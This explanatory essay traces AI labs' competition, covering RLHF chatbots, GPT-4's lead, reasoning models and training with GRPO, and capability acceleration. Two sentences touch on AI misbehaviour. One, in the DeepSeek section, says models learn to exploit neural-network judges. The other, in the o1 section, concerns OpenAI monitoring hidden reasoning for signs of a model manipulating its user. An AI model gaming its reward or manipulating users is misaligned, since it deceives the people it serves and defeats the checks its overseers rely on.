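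Rivals learned the rest from published work. Stiennon and colleagues released code and a dataset of more than 64,000 comparisons between summaries. Bai and colleagues used that dataset in their own experiments, said their work had benefited from such releases, and published their helpfulness data in return. OpenAI also took up ideas from its rivals. Ouyang and colleagues judged InstructGPT by whether it was helpful, honest and harmless, the definition of a well-behaved assistant that Askell and colleagues had proposed at Anthropic. DeepMind adapted the same three terms for Sparrow.

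### ChatGPT, Claude and Bard

OpenAI (2022) said it trained ChatGPT in the same way as InstructGPT, except that the human trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. The base model belonged to the GPT-3.5 series and had finished training in early 2022. ChatGPT was new mainly in that anyone with an OpenAI account could hold a conversation with it for free. Sam Altman presented it as a first step towards talking to computers in ordinary language, in a post of 30 November quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*. The same article pointed out that DeepMind had recently shown Sparrow, which, unlike ChatGPT, could look up current information.

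The New York Times reported in December 2022 that Google's management had declared a "code red" over the threat to its search business. Google already had a conversational model, LaMDA, which it had announced in 2021. In February 2023 it announced Bard, a chatbot that ran on a version of LaMDA, one day before Microsoft presented a Bing chatbot that used OpenAI's technology.

When Google announced Bard, a promotional video for the chatbot contained a factual error, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost $100 billion in market value, according to Thurrott's *Google’s Bard AI Launches in Early Access Today*. The fall lends some support to the view that Google had more to lose from a chatbot's mistakes than OpenAI did, but investors may also have been reacting to Microsoft's challenge in search.

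Google let the public try Bard on 21 March. *Try Bard and share your feedback* (Hsiao and Collins, 2023) described it as an early experiment, available only in the United States and Britain. Users had to join a waiting list (Liedtke, 2023, *Google just opened up a waitlist for its ‘Bard’ chatbot*). Glaese and colleagues had warned that Sparrow's rules needed substantial expansion before real-world use, so it would not have been a quick alternative.

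Anthropic had opened Claude more widely a week earlier, on 14 March. Between its April 2022 paper and the launch, it had found a way to use less human labour. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), its researchers started with a model trained with human feedback to be helpful, then used an AI model's judgements to train it to be harmless. Anthropic offered two versions of Claude, one faster and cheaper than the other, and invited businesses to request access (*Introducing Claude*, 2023). OpenAI presented GPT-4 the same day, which somewhat overshadowed the news about Claude, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic introduces Claude, an AI assistant trained by an AI*.

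### When to start the clock

The figures of 104 and 111 days are measured from the release of ChatGPT, the first of these chatbots to reach a mass audience. But entry lag is measured from the first product, and OpenAI had sold instruction-tuned models long before ChatGPT. Measuring from the first of those models increases the lag from under four months to more than two years.

| OpenAI product | Date | Time until Claude | Time until Bard |
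|---|---|---|---|
| First InstructGPT models, in beta | January 2021 | about 26 months | about 26 months |
| InstructGPT becomes the default for API customers | 27 January 2022 | 411 days | 418 days |
| davinci-003 | 28 November 2022 | 106 days | 113 days |
| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | 104 days | 111 days |

The first row is the right one to use for instruction tuning because the early InstructGPT models, though trained only on demonstrations, were products that followed instructions. The 26-month lag is long partly because nobody outside OpenAI could see how much the method would matter commercially, and partly because neither rival was selling a language model.

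The starting date for RLHF is less clear. OpenAI credited the method when it made InstructGPT the default in January 2022, but disclosed in a footnote to the announcement that it had trained the models it sold slightly differently. It used no reinforcement learning for davinci-002, a later model in the series. OpenAI fine-tuned that model on demonstrations and on answers that labellers had given the top score, according to Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*. Many outsiders had assumed that davinci-002 was trained with RLHF, and one researcher who had blamed RLHF for its odd behaviour published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. OpenAI used the full procedure, with a reward model and PPO, for the next model, davinci-003, which it released two days before ChatGPT.

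Scale AI's comparison of the two models suggests what the last step added. When asked to classify 250 restaurant and shop reviews without examples, davinci-003 was more than 30% more accurate than davinci-002. With four examples in the prompt, it was slightly less accurate, at 87.2% against 91.6%. Its summaries were also about 65% longer. The tests were small, and Scale had an interest in a good result because it had supplied the human feedback for davinci-003. Still, the results fit OpenAI's account that the method makes existing abilities easier to use, which matters most to people who type a plain request.

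On this evidence, Anthropic's entry lag for the full method was about three and a half months (104 days), which is if anything too long. Claude was in a closed test in late 2022, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches Claude, a Chatbot To Rival OpenAI's ChatGPT*, and it reached some users through Notion, Quora and DuckDuckGo in the weeks before its launch. Google's figure is less certain. Google trained the published version of LaMDA on people's ratings of single answers, using supervised learning and ranking but no reinforcement learning. Bard's launch therefore marks Google's entry into public chatbots, but may not mark its first use of RLHF in a product.

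## GPT-4's year in first place and how it ended

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. No other model scored higher on Epoch AI's index for the next 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus surpassed it.

The 352-day count ends on 29 February 2024, but Anthropic did not launch Claude 3 Opus until 4 March. Epoch uses the earlier date because it dates models by version, and Anthropic gave this version the technical name "claude-3-opus-20240229". GPT-4 led for 356 days if the count runs to the public launch.

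Missing models create a bigger uncertainty. Epoch AI has no score for PaLM 2, Gemini Ultra, the first version of Gemini 1.5 Pro or the first version of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, all of which came out during those months. GPT-4 may have lost first place earlier than the index shows, so other evidence is needed to check the date.

### GPT-4 at launch

GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, almost 19 points more than Chinchilla had a year before. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists 70.7% as the best result from another company's language model under similar conditions, and 75.2% for a specially tuned version of Google's PaLM. On HumanEval, which asks for short Python programs, GPT-4 scored 67.0%, compared with 48.1% for GPT-3.5 and 26.2% for PaLM. GPT-4 also passed a simulated American bar exam with a score around the top 10% of candidates, while GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom 10%.

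GPT-4 did not lead on every test. It ranked in the bottom 5% on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, and scored below GPT-3.5 on AMC 10, a school mathematics contest. On DROP, a reading test that involves arithmetic, it scored 80.9, while a specialised system scored 88.4. Its 92.0% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, is hard to compare with other models' scores because OpenAI had included some of the benchmark's practice problems in the training data. People comparing answers to 5,214 real user prompts preferred GPT-4's to GPT-3.5's 70.2% of the time, a clear win but a less dramatic one than its improvement on the bar exam.

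OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to the *GPT-4 System Card*, its report on the model's risks. That was three months before it released ChatGPT and seven months before it launched GPT-4. When OpenAI introduced the public to chatbots with a GPT-3.5 model, it already had a much stronger one. In August 2022 it also began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 for dangers, and it says it spent six months making the model safer.

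Measured from August 2022, when GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI's lead over Claude 3 Opus was about 18 months. This is an upper limit, since Anthropic must also have finished training its model some time before releasing it. The August version of GPT-4 was less polished than the one released the following March, and OpenAI describes the risks of the two versions separately. But the early version probably had most of the ability that exams measure, since OpenAI found that training on human feedback made no difference, on average, to GPT-4's results on multiple-choice exams.

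GPT-4 changed again after its release. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March version with OpenAI's June version on the same tasks. Accuracy at distinguishing prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the June version was less likely to reason step by step when asked. The June version did better on questions that required several pieces of knowledge. On the ECI, it scores four points lower than the March version, which holds the 352-day record.

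### The challengers of 2023

Google responded first, with PaLM 2 in May 2023. It scored 78.4% on MMLU, eight points below GPT-4, and 34.4% on MATH, a set of competition problems, to GPT-4's 52.9%. These figures come from Google's *Gemini* (2023), the paper on its next family of models. PaLM 2 was slightly ahead on DROP, with 82.0 to GPT-4's 80.9, and the two were level on grade-school mathematics translated into other languages.

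Anthropic released Claude 2 in July. It scored 78.5% on MMLU, the field's best-known test, and 70.0% on HumanEval, beating GPT-4's launch result there. Among the 2023 MMLU scores that Google lists for other companies' models, the highest after GPT-4's is 79.6%, by the start-up Inflection AI. So after eight months, nobody else had come within six points of GPT-4 on MMLU.

The ECI shows a similar gap, though a less certain one.

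| Model | Company | Version or launch date | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March version | OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 125.8 | 121.4 to 133.4 |
| GPT-4, June version | OpenAI | 13 June 2023 | 121.7 | 118.4 to 125.2 |
| Claude 2 | Anthropic | 11 July 2023 | 119.4 | 115.7 to 125.4 |
| Claude Instant | Anthropic | 9 August 2023 | 120.9 | 117.5 to 125.0 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Google DeepMind | 13 December 2023 | 116.7 | 113.9 to 121.1 |
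| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 4 March 2024 | 126.9 | 124.5 to 131.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April version | OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 127.6 | 124.9 to 131.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, May version | Google DeepMind | 14 May 2024 | 127.1 | 124.3 to 131.7 |

Claude 2 scored more than six points below the March version of GPT-4 but only about two below the June version. Claude Instant, which Anthropic sold as its cheaper and faster model, scored higher than Claude 2, and both Claude models' intervals overlap with those of both GPT-4 versions. The 2023 scores are too noisy to show exactly how far behind Anthropic was.

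### Gemini Ultra and the 90% score

Google DeepMind announced Gemini 1.0 on 6 December 2023, in three sizes. Google reported that the largest, Gemini Ultra, beat the previous best results on 30 of 32 benchmarks. It scored 90.0% on MMLU, just above the 89.8% that the test's creators had estimated for human experts. GPT-4 scored 87.3% in the same comparison.

Gemini Ultra needed an unusual method to get that score. It answered each question 32 times, writing out its reasoning each time. If enough of the answers agreed, Google took the most common one. Otherwise, Google discarded all 32 and used the answer the model gave without written reasoning. Google chose the threshold for agreement using a separate set of questions.

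The simpler, standard method puts five examples in the prompt and takes a single answer. With this method Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, below the 86.4% that OpenAI had reported for GPT-4. An appendix to the Gemini paper lets readers separate the effects of the different steps.

| Method on MMLU | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt, one answer | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| One direct answer, with Google testing both models | 84.0% | 84.2% |
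| Most common of 32 reasoned answers | 85.0% | 87.3% |
| Most common of 32, or a direct answer if too few agree | 90.0% | 87.3% |

GPT-4 is ahead on the first three rows, though only by 0.2 points on the second. Almost all of Gemini Ultra's gain comes from the fallback to a direct answer, which adds five points to its score and nothing to GPT-4's, possibly because MMLU mainly tests knowledge and writing out the reasoning can reduce accuracy. *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (2023) found that writing out the reasoning lowered some scores in its own MMLU tests. The 90.0% is a fair measure of what Gemini Ultra could do with up to 33 attempts at each question, but it does not show that the model knew more than GPT-4. Without the fallback, Gemini Ultra would have stayed below the human experts.

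On other text benchmarks, the two models' scores were mostly close. Google reported 53.2% for Gemini Ultra and 52.9% for GPT-4 on MATH, and 83.6% and 83.1% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. On 150 recent questions from American mathematics competitions, Gemini Ultra led by 32% to 30%, a difference of three questions. It was clearly ahead on HumanEval, with 74.4% to 67.0%, but led by only one point on Google's own new programming test, whose problems had never been on the web. GPT-4 was well ahead on HellaSwag, with 95.3% to 87.8%. Google warned that this benchmark was sensitive to training data. A hundred extra training steps on related web pages raised Gemini Ultra's score to 96.0% in a slightly different version of the test.

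Google had a stronger case that Gemini Ultra beat GPT-4 on images. On MMMU, which asks college-level questions about pictures and diagrams, Gemini Ultra scored 59.4% and GPT-4 scored 56.8% when each had one attempt. Google advertised a margin of more than five points, but that again compared 32 attempts by its own model with one by OpenAI's.

Outsiders could not check these results in December, because only the smaller Gemini Pro was available. Google had reported that Gemini Pro beat GPT-3.5 on the standard MMLU test, 71.8% to 70%. *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* found Gemini Pro slightly behind the newer GPT-3.5 Turbo and far behind GPT-4 Turbo. That result is weak evidence of Gemini Ultra's ability, but it gave customers no reason to think Google had caught up.

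Whether Gemini Ultra ended GPT-4's lead therefore depends on what counts. If announcements and Google's preferred testing method count, it took first place in December 2023, after 267 days. If only models available to customers count, it could not have taken first place before 8 February 2024, when Google released it to paying subscribers. Even then, it did not rank first on the standard MMLU test. Gemini Ultra is best described as roughly matching GPT-4 on text and slightly surpassing it on images. The choice of criteria hardly changes the length of GPT-4's lead, because subscribers got Gemini Ultra only 25 days before Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus. It matters more for deciding which company caught up first.

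### Which model overtook GPT-4

Google's second claim rests on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which it announced on 15 February 2024, two weeks before the date Claude 3 Opus takes the lead on the ECI. The version released in May scores 127.1, slightly higher than Claude 3 Opus. If the February version was equally good, Google DeepMind passed GPT-4 first. But Epoch AI has no score for the February version, and Google had three months to improve the model. By May, OpenAI's latest GPT-4 Turbo was ahead of Gemini 1.5 Pro.

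Claude 3 Opus has the clearest claim to have overtaken GPT-4 because it has a score, but its margin is only one point and the intervals overlap heavily. Epoch AI acknowledges that several leads would last longer if it required a statistically significant difference. Under a much stricter rule, which requires a model's whole interval to lie above GPT-4's, no rival overtook GPT-4 before OpenAI's own o1-mini did in September 2024, 18 months after GPT-4's release.

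The first version of GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI introduced on 6 November 2023, has no ECI score, so it is unclear whether Claude 3 Opus ever took the lead from OpenAI. If that version was already as capable as the one from April 2024, which scores 127.6, then the original GPT-4 lost first place to it after 237 days and Claude 3 Opus never led. If it would have scored below 126.9, Anthropic did lead, but only for the 40 days from 29 February to 9 April 2024.

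Votes on Arena support the second possibility. On 26 March 2024, about three weeks after its launch, Claude 3 Opus narrowly displaced GPT-4 Turbo from first place there. Users' preferences are not the same as capability, but this is the most direct comparison with the version OpenAI was then offering. Anthropic therefore probably overtook OpenAI when Claude overtook GPT-4, although OpenAI soon regained first place.

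### Why the lead lasted so long

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes GPT-4 as an outlier at launch that rivals took a long time to match. One obvious reason is computing power. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train, about 67 times as many as GPT-3, eight times as many as PaLM and five times as many as Claude 2. Epoch rates its GPT-4 estimate as likely and its Claude 2 estimate as speculative. Google needed a much larger training run to compete. It says that training Gemini Ultra used chips in several data centres and was a significant increase in scale over PaLM 2.

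OpenAI could take on such a large run partly because it had learned to predict the result. OpenAI trained small models in the same way and fitted their error in predicting text, L, to the computing power used, C:

L(C) = aC^b + c

The constant c is error that no amount of computing removes. The rest shrinks as C grows, because b is negative. If b were −0.05, for example, 10,000 times as much computing would cut that part of the error by 37%. OpenAI made its forecast shortly after the main run began, using models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing. The forecast was accurate, so long before the run finished, OpenAI had good evidence that the expense would pay off.

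Scale does not fully explain the differences in scores. Epoch AI estimates that Falcon-180B, an open model from Abu Dhabi, used about as much computing as Claude 2, but it scores eight points lower, although the interval around its score is wide. In June 2024 the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen2-72B, which scores within half a point of the original GPT-4 and used about a seventh of the computing. Developers had found ways to get much more from the same resources, so rivals could eventually reach GPT-4's level without a training run as large.

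The other strong explanation is that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 early. It had the trained model four months before Google declared its "code red" over ChatGPT, so it was far ahead when its largest rival began to treat chatbots as urgent. OpenAI then held the model back out of caution. If it had released GPT-4 in the autumn of 2022, its measured lead would probably have been even longer.

Secrecy may have helped too. OpenAI was less open about GPT-4 than it had been about GPT-3, and withheld the model's size, computing power, data and training method, citing competition and safety. But it published GPT-4's scores, so rivals knew that a much better model was possible, even if they had to work out how to build it.

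Google's reorganisation explains less. The company merged its two AI teams in April 2023, and the merged laboratory announced Gemini Ultra less than eight months later. DeepMind had taken about as long to train Gopher after GPT-3 appeared. The merger may have sped Google up or slowed it down, as the dates are consistent with both. The merger also cannot explain why Anthropic took just as long.

Rivals' slow releases explain even less of GPT-4's year in first place. Google waited 64 days between announcing Gemini Ultra and offering it to subscribers, but OpenAI had itself held GPT-4 back for seven months. The best explanation for the lead is that OpenAI finished a very large training run early. Secrecy may also have helped.

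### The judgement in October 2024

By the autumn of 2024, the investor Nathan Benaich and his collaborators had concluded in their annual *State of AI* report that OpenAI's lead had largely eroded. According to Kahn's (2024) summary of the report, *OpenAI's lead over other AI companies has largely vanished*, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5, Grok 2 from Elon Musk's xAI and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had all matched or narrowly beaten GPT-4o, OpenAI's successor to GPT-4 Turbo, on some benchmarks. But OpenAI's new o1 still had an edge in reasoning.

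ECI scores broadly support the report's conclusion about ordinary chat models. Llama 3.1 405B scores about 129, almost the same as the August version of GPT-4o, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the September version of Gemini 1.5 Pro score higher. But OpenAI had already opened a new gap with o1-mini, which was trained with a different method and scores 136.6, nearly four points above the best of these rivals.

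Customers benefited from the closer competition. Benaich told Kahn that companies with similar models had to compete on price, while engineers were also making the models cheaper to run. By October 2024, GPT-4o cost about a hundredth as much per token as GPT-4 had at launch.

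## How quickly rivals reproduced reasoning models

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. Google released one 98 days later and Anthropic 165 days later. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released 194 days after o1-preview, took first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Rivals had needed much larger pretraining runs to compete with GPT-4, but they could build a reasoning model from a base model they already had.

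### Learning from answers that a computer can check

Language models solve more problems when they write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Since 2022, users had known that they could prompt a model to do this by asking it to think step by step. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, described o1 as a specialised extension of that trick. OpenAI's advance was to use large-scale reinforcement learning to train a model to reason well.

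OpenAI did not publish its training algorithm, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one way to train a reasoning model. The training starts with problems that a computer can mark, such as mathematics questions with one numerical answer or programming tasks with test cases. The model writes several solutions to each problem. A program checks the final answers but not the working, and training then makes the successful solutions more likely.

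DeepSeek's algorithm is called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For a question q, the model samples a group of G solutions, o_1 to o_G, and each earns a reward r. The algorithm compares each reward with the rest of the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A_i is the solution's advantage, which is positive if the solution did better than the group's average. Leaving out two safeguards, training then adjusts the model's parameters to increase this quantity:

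J = (1/G) × Σ A_i × π_new(o_i|q) / π_old(o_i|q)

π_old is the probability that the model gave solution o_i before the adjustment, and π_new is the probability afterwards. J rises when above-average solutions become more likely and below-average ones less likely. Methods of this type are known as policy gradients. The policy is the model's rule for choosing what to write, and the gradient is the direction in which to change the parameters.

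Suppose the problem is to find the remainder when 7¹⁰⁰ is divided by 5. The correct answer is 1. Four sampled solutions end in 1, 2, 4 and 2, so their rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct solution gets an advantage of +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. Before the adjustment, J is zero. If the adjustment makes the correct solution 10% more likely and each wrong one 5% less likely, J rises to about 0.065.

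The training rewards or penalises a whole solution, so a faulty step becomes more likely if the solution happens to reach the right answer. Good steps prevail only over many samples. If all four solutions are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The problems therefore have to suit the model's current ability.

One of the two safeguards penalizes drift, as in training on human feedback. The other limits how much a single adjustment can gain from changing a solution's probability. DeepSeek sampled 16 solutions to each of 32 questions at every step, for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million solutions in all. It rewarded the model for correct answers and for keeping its reasoning in a marked section. It did not use a second neural network to judge the reasoning, because it had found that models learn to exploit such judges.

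During this training, DeepSeek's experimental model R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest for high-school students. Its solutions also became steadily longer, although DeepSeek did not reward length. Each token takes another pass through the network, so the model had learned to use more computation on each question. Users can add more computation by sampling several answers, and when DeepSeek took the most common of 16, R1-Zero's score rose to 86.7%.

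### What OpenAI showed and what it hid

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compared GPT-4o with the new o1-preview and the stronger o1, which was not yet on sale.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2024, most common of 64 answers | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
| Codeforces rating | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |
| Codeforces, percentile among human competitors | 11th | 62nd | 89th |
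| GPQA Diamond, one attempt | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |

GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult questions in biology, chemistry and physics. (Elsewhere in the same announcement, OpenAI puts GPT-4o's average on AIME at 12%.)

OpenAI's headline claims, including the 89th percentile on Codeforces, were about o1, which reached developers only on 17 December, as *Google adds Thinking Mode to Flash 2.0* reported. In September, customers got o1-preview instead. It was still a large advance over GPT-4o, scoring nearly five times as high on AIME, but its gains were uneven. On GPQA Diamond, it improved on GPT-4o from 59.5% to 89.4% in physics but only from 61.6% to 65.9% in biology. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* reported that in blind comparisons, people preferred o1-preview for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but GPT-4o for personal writing.

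OpenAI disclosed the central idea, reinforcement learning on a chain of thought. It also published two graphs showing that o1's accuracy on AIME rose with the computing power used in training and with the computing power used to answer. Rivals could learn from these that the method worked and that more computing power would probably help. OpenAI did not disclose the algorithm, the training problems or the size of the model.

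OpenAI also hid the raw reasoning and showed users a summary written by a model. It said it might one day monitor the reasoning for signs that a model was manipulating its user. This would work only if OpenAI did not train the model to make its reasoning presentable, and OpenAI did not want to show users reasoning without that training. It also cited competitive advantage but did not elaborate. A rival that can read a model's reasoning can train its own model to imitate it.

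### Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic follow

The scores below are those that Epoch AI published on 1 September 2026.

| Model | Company | Release | Days after o1-preview | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 0 | 135.8 | 132.2 to 139.3 |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 0 | 136.6 | 133.0 to 138.0 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 17 December 2024 | 96 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
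| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, first version | Google DeepMind | 19 December 2024 | 98 | none | none |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 130 | 139.7 | 137.3 to 140.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, second version | Google DeepMind | 21 January 2025 | 131 | 136.2 | 131.1 to 139.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 February 2025 | 165 | 141.8 | 139.7 to 143.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 25 March 2025 | 194 | 144.6 | 142.6 to 147.3 |

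Google's first reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, was an experimental version of its fast, cheap model. It accepted only about 32,000 tokens of input and could produce only text, according to Maginative. Neowin noted in *Google takes on OpenAI o1 series* that Google published no benchmark scores with it. In *Google unveils its first Gemini 2.0 ‘reasoning’ AI model*, Albergotti (2024) repeated TechCrunch's finding that the model miscounted the Rs in "strawberry". Voters on Arena still ranked it first in every category, while the ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash had been third overall. Unlike OpenAI, Google let users read the model's reasoning.

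A month later Google updated the model and this time published scores. 9to5Google (2025) reported 73.3% on AIME 2024 and 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, which would put it ahead of o1-preview on both tests and almost level with o1 on AIME. In other results collected by Epoch AI, the January version of Flash Thinking trailed o1, scoring 58% to o1's 73% on a mathematics benchmark and 53% to 83% on Fiction.liveBench, which tests understanding of long texts. Its ECI score is about the same as those of OpenAI's two September models and more than six points below o1's. Google thus had a reasoning model on the market 98 days after o1-preview and roughly matched o1-preview after 131, but by then OpenAI had released the stronger o1.

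DeepSeek released R1 the day before Google's update. Anyone could download the model's trained parameters, and DeepSeek also published the first full recipe for a reasoning model. R1's ECI score is three points above o1-mini's, making it the first of these rival models to outscore both of OpenAI's September releases.

Anthropic took longer to release a reasoning model. By the time it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba also had reasoning models, and *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (Willison, 2025) listed Mistral and Meta as the only big model families still without one. But Anthropic's first reasoning model scored within a point of o1 on the ECI, much closer than Google's first had.

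Anthropic also chose a different design from OpenAI, which sold its reasoning models separately from GPT-4o. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could answer at once or reason first, as the user preferred. Developers could cap its reasoning at any length up to 128,000 tokens, and Anthropic made the reasoning visible. Output cost $15 per million tokens, a quarter of o1's price. Anthropic said in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025) that it had put somewhat less effort into mathematics and programming contests and more into the tasks businesses use models for. That choice may have held down the model's scores on contests such as AIME, where o1 had made its most dramatic gains.

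Google took first place on the ECI with its second reasoning model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Gemini 2.5*, Kavukcuoglu (2025) announced that the model led Arena by a significant margin and had scored 18.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test written by specialists in many subjects. TechRepublic's *Google’s Gemini 2.5 Pro is Better at Coding, Math & Science* reports scores of 84.0% on GPQA Diamond, almost seven points above o1's, and 86.7% on the 2025 AIME. The model achieved these results without majority voting or similar techniques that raise the cost of an answer.

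Gemini 2.5 Pro scores two points above o1 on the ECI, but the intervals overlap slightly, and a margin that small is some reason for caution. In May, Google released a new version with improvements in coding. It scores 143.0, lower than the March version and barely above o1.

The release date of Gemini 2.5 Pro is also uncertain, since Google lists the experimental release on 25 March but Epoch lists the model under 31 March in its September 2026 data. The later date would extend o1's 98 days in first place to 104. By July 2026, only GPT-4 had led for longer, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Gemini 2.5 Pro led for 22 days from its release, until OpenAI's o3 overtook it.

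### Why rivals needed so little time

OpenAI's announcement must have helped, because it showed every competitor which method to try and gave evidence that the method was worth further investment, much as the GPT-3 paper had done for large models. Albergotti wrote that Flash Thinking used techniques o1 had pioneered. But Google has not said when it began the project, so outsiders cannot tell whether it started work in September 2024 or was already well advanced by then.

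Google's executives stressed their company's earlier work. When the January version of Flash Thinking came out, Demis Hassabis said Google had been pioneering such planning systems for over a decade, starting with AlphaGo, its program for the board game Go. Kavukcuoglu said Google had long explored both reinforcement learning and chain-of-thought prompting. The record partly supports these claims, though executives have an interest in not appearing to copy a rival. PaLM's step-by-step solutions and DeepMind's GopherCite, which was trained with reinforcement learning, both date from 2022.

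Anthropic had experience with reinforcement learning, and in the months before o1 its Claude models were already writing some reasoning that users did not see, according to *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*. The article describes OpenAI as having taken the technique much further. Both rivals therefore had the techniques needed for a reasoning model in 2024, but how close either was to combining them can only be inferred.

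Google released Flash Thinking 32 days before R1 came out, so DeepSeek's published recipe cannot explain Google's quick entry. The recipe could have helped with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released 35 days after R1, or Gemini 2.5 Pro, released 64 days after it, but there is no direct evidence that it did. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) traces the training method of the Gemini 2.5 models to Flash Thinking.

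The recipe clearly did help developers outside the leading laboratories. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) surveys attempts to reproduce R1 in the first three months or so after its release. Many used GRPO and the same two rewards, for a correct answer and for the right format. One team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems, and another trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 105,000. But both teams started with small models that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's output, so they were extending DeepSeek's work more than reproducing it from scratch.

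Cost is probably the biggest difference from the race to match GPT-4. In January 2025 Dario Amodei wrote that all companies were still spending little on this stage of training, and that going from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for huge gains. He knew what Anthropic was spending, but could only have been estimating for its competitors. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* quotes Amodei and puts post-training at about 20% of the total for R1, so even there most of the effort had gone into the base model.

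DeepSeek's R1 is the best-documented example of how much a company could gain without new pretraining. DeepSeek built it on the base model of DeepSeek-V3, which it had released 25 days before R1, and R1 scores almost seven points higher than V3 on the ECI. OpenAI may have done the same with o1. AI Futures Project infers from the models' prices and knowledge cutoffs that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o. If so, further training raised OpenAI's ECI score from about 129 to 143.

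The method also needed little human labour. Mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers are easier to come by than the contractors' judgements and customers' requests behind InstructGPT. Hiding o1's reasoning gave OpenAI only limited protection for a similar reason. By DeepSeek's account, R1-Zero learned to reason from rewards alone, without first imitating any worked examples. (DeepSeek did use several thousand examples for R1 itself, mainly to make its reasoning readable.)

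Low cost and existing expertise are therefore the best explanation for how quickly the rivals entered, and expertise especially helps explain why Google needed only 98 days. Google copied OpenAI's new method, but it overtook o1 and took first place partly by improving pretraining. Kavukcuoglu credited Gemini 2.5 Pro's performance to a much better base model as well as better post-training. According to Google's technical report, a better network design and more stable training made the model considerably stronger straight out of pretraining, and Google then used more computing for reinforcement learning than before.

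### The frontier speeds up

Epoch AI finds that the highest ECI score rose by about 6 points a year before reasoning models and about 14 a year afterwards. It fitted one straight line to the ten successive leaders among ordinary models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and another to the 13 leading reasoning models, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5. On the day OpenAI released o1-preview, the line for reasoning models was already 4.7 points above the line for ordinary models, or about nine months of progress at the old rate.

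When leads are measured in days, faster progress can make rivals appear to catch up without getting any closer in capability. A company two points behind the frontier was about four months behind at the old pace, but is only about seven weeks behind at the new one.

To test for acceleration, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to past results and checked how well each predicted later ones. On three of four measures, including the ECI, Epoch found strong evidence of acceleration, and separate lines for ordinary and reasoning models predicted best overall. On the fourth, the WeirdML test of machine-learning tasks, progress continued at a steady rate. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too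 few to rule out acceleration.

The three measures on which progress accelerated focus on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. Progress in other areas may have been slower. Epoch also cannot isolate the cause of the acceleration, because companies began using more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more computing per answer within the same few months.

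The acceleration also seems to have begun too early for reasoning models to have caused it. In a previous analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the pace rose from about 8 points a year to about 15 in April 2024, five months before o1-preview. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* raises the same problem for data from METR, an evaluator that measures how long a task AI can complete. The faster trend in that data appears to start in February or March 2024, and several models without built-in reasoning fit it.

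The jump in September 2024 partly explains how an analysis can date the acceleration to months before the first reasoning model. Epoch's steeper line, extended backwards, meets the older one in February 2024. An analysis that fits a continuous line with one bend cannot show a jump, so it tends to put the bend near that crossing point. An early date is therefore compatible with reasoning models having caused most of the acceleration, but it does not prove that they did.

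## Coding agents and Anthropic's lead in software work

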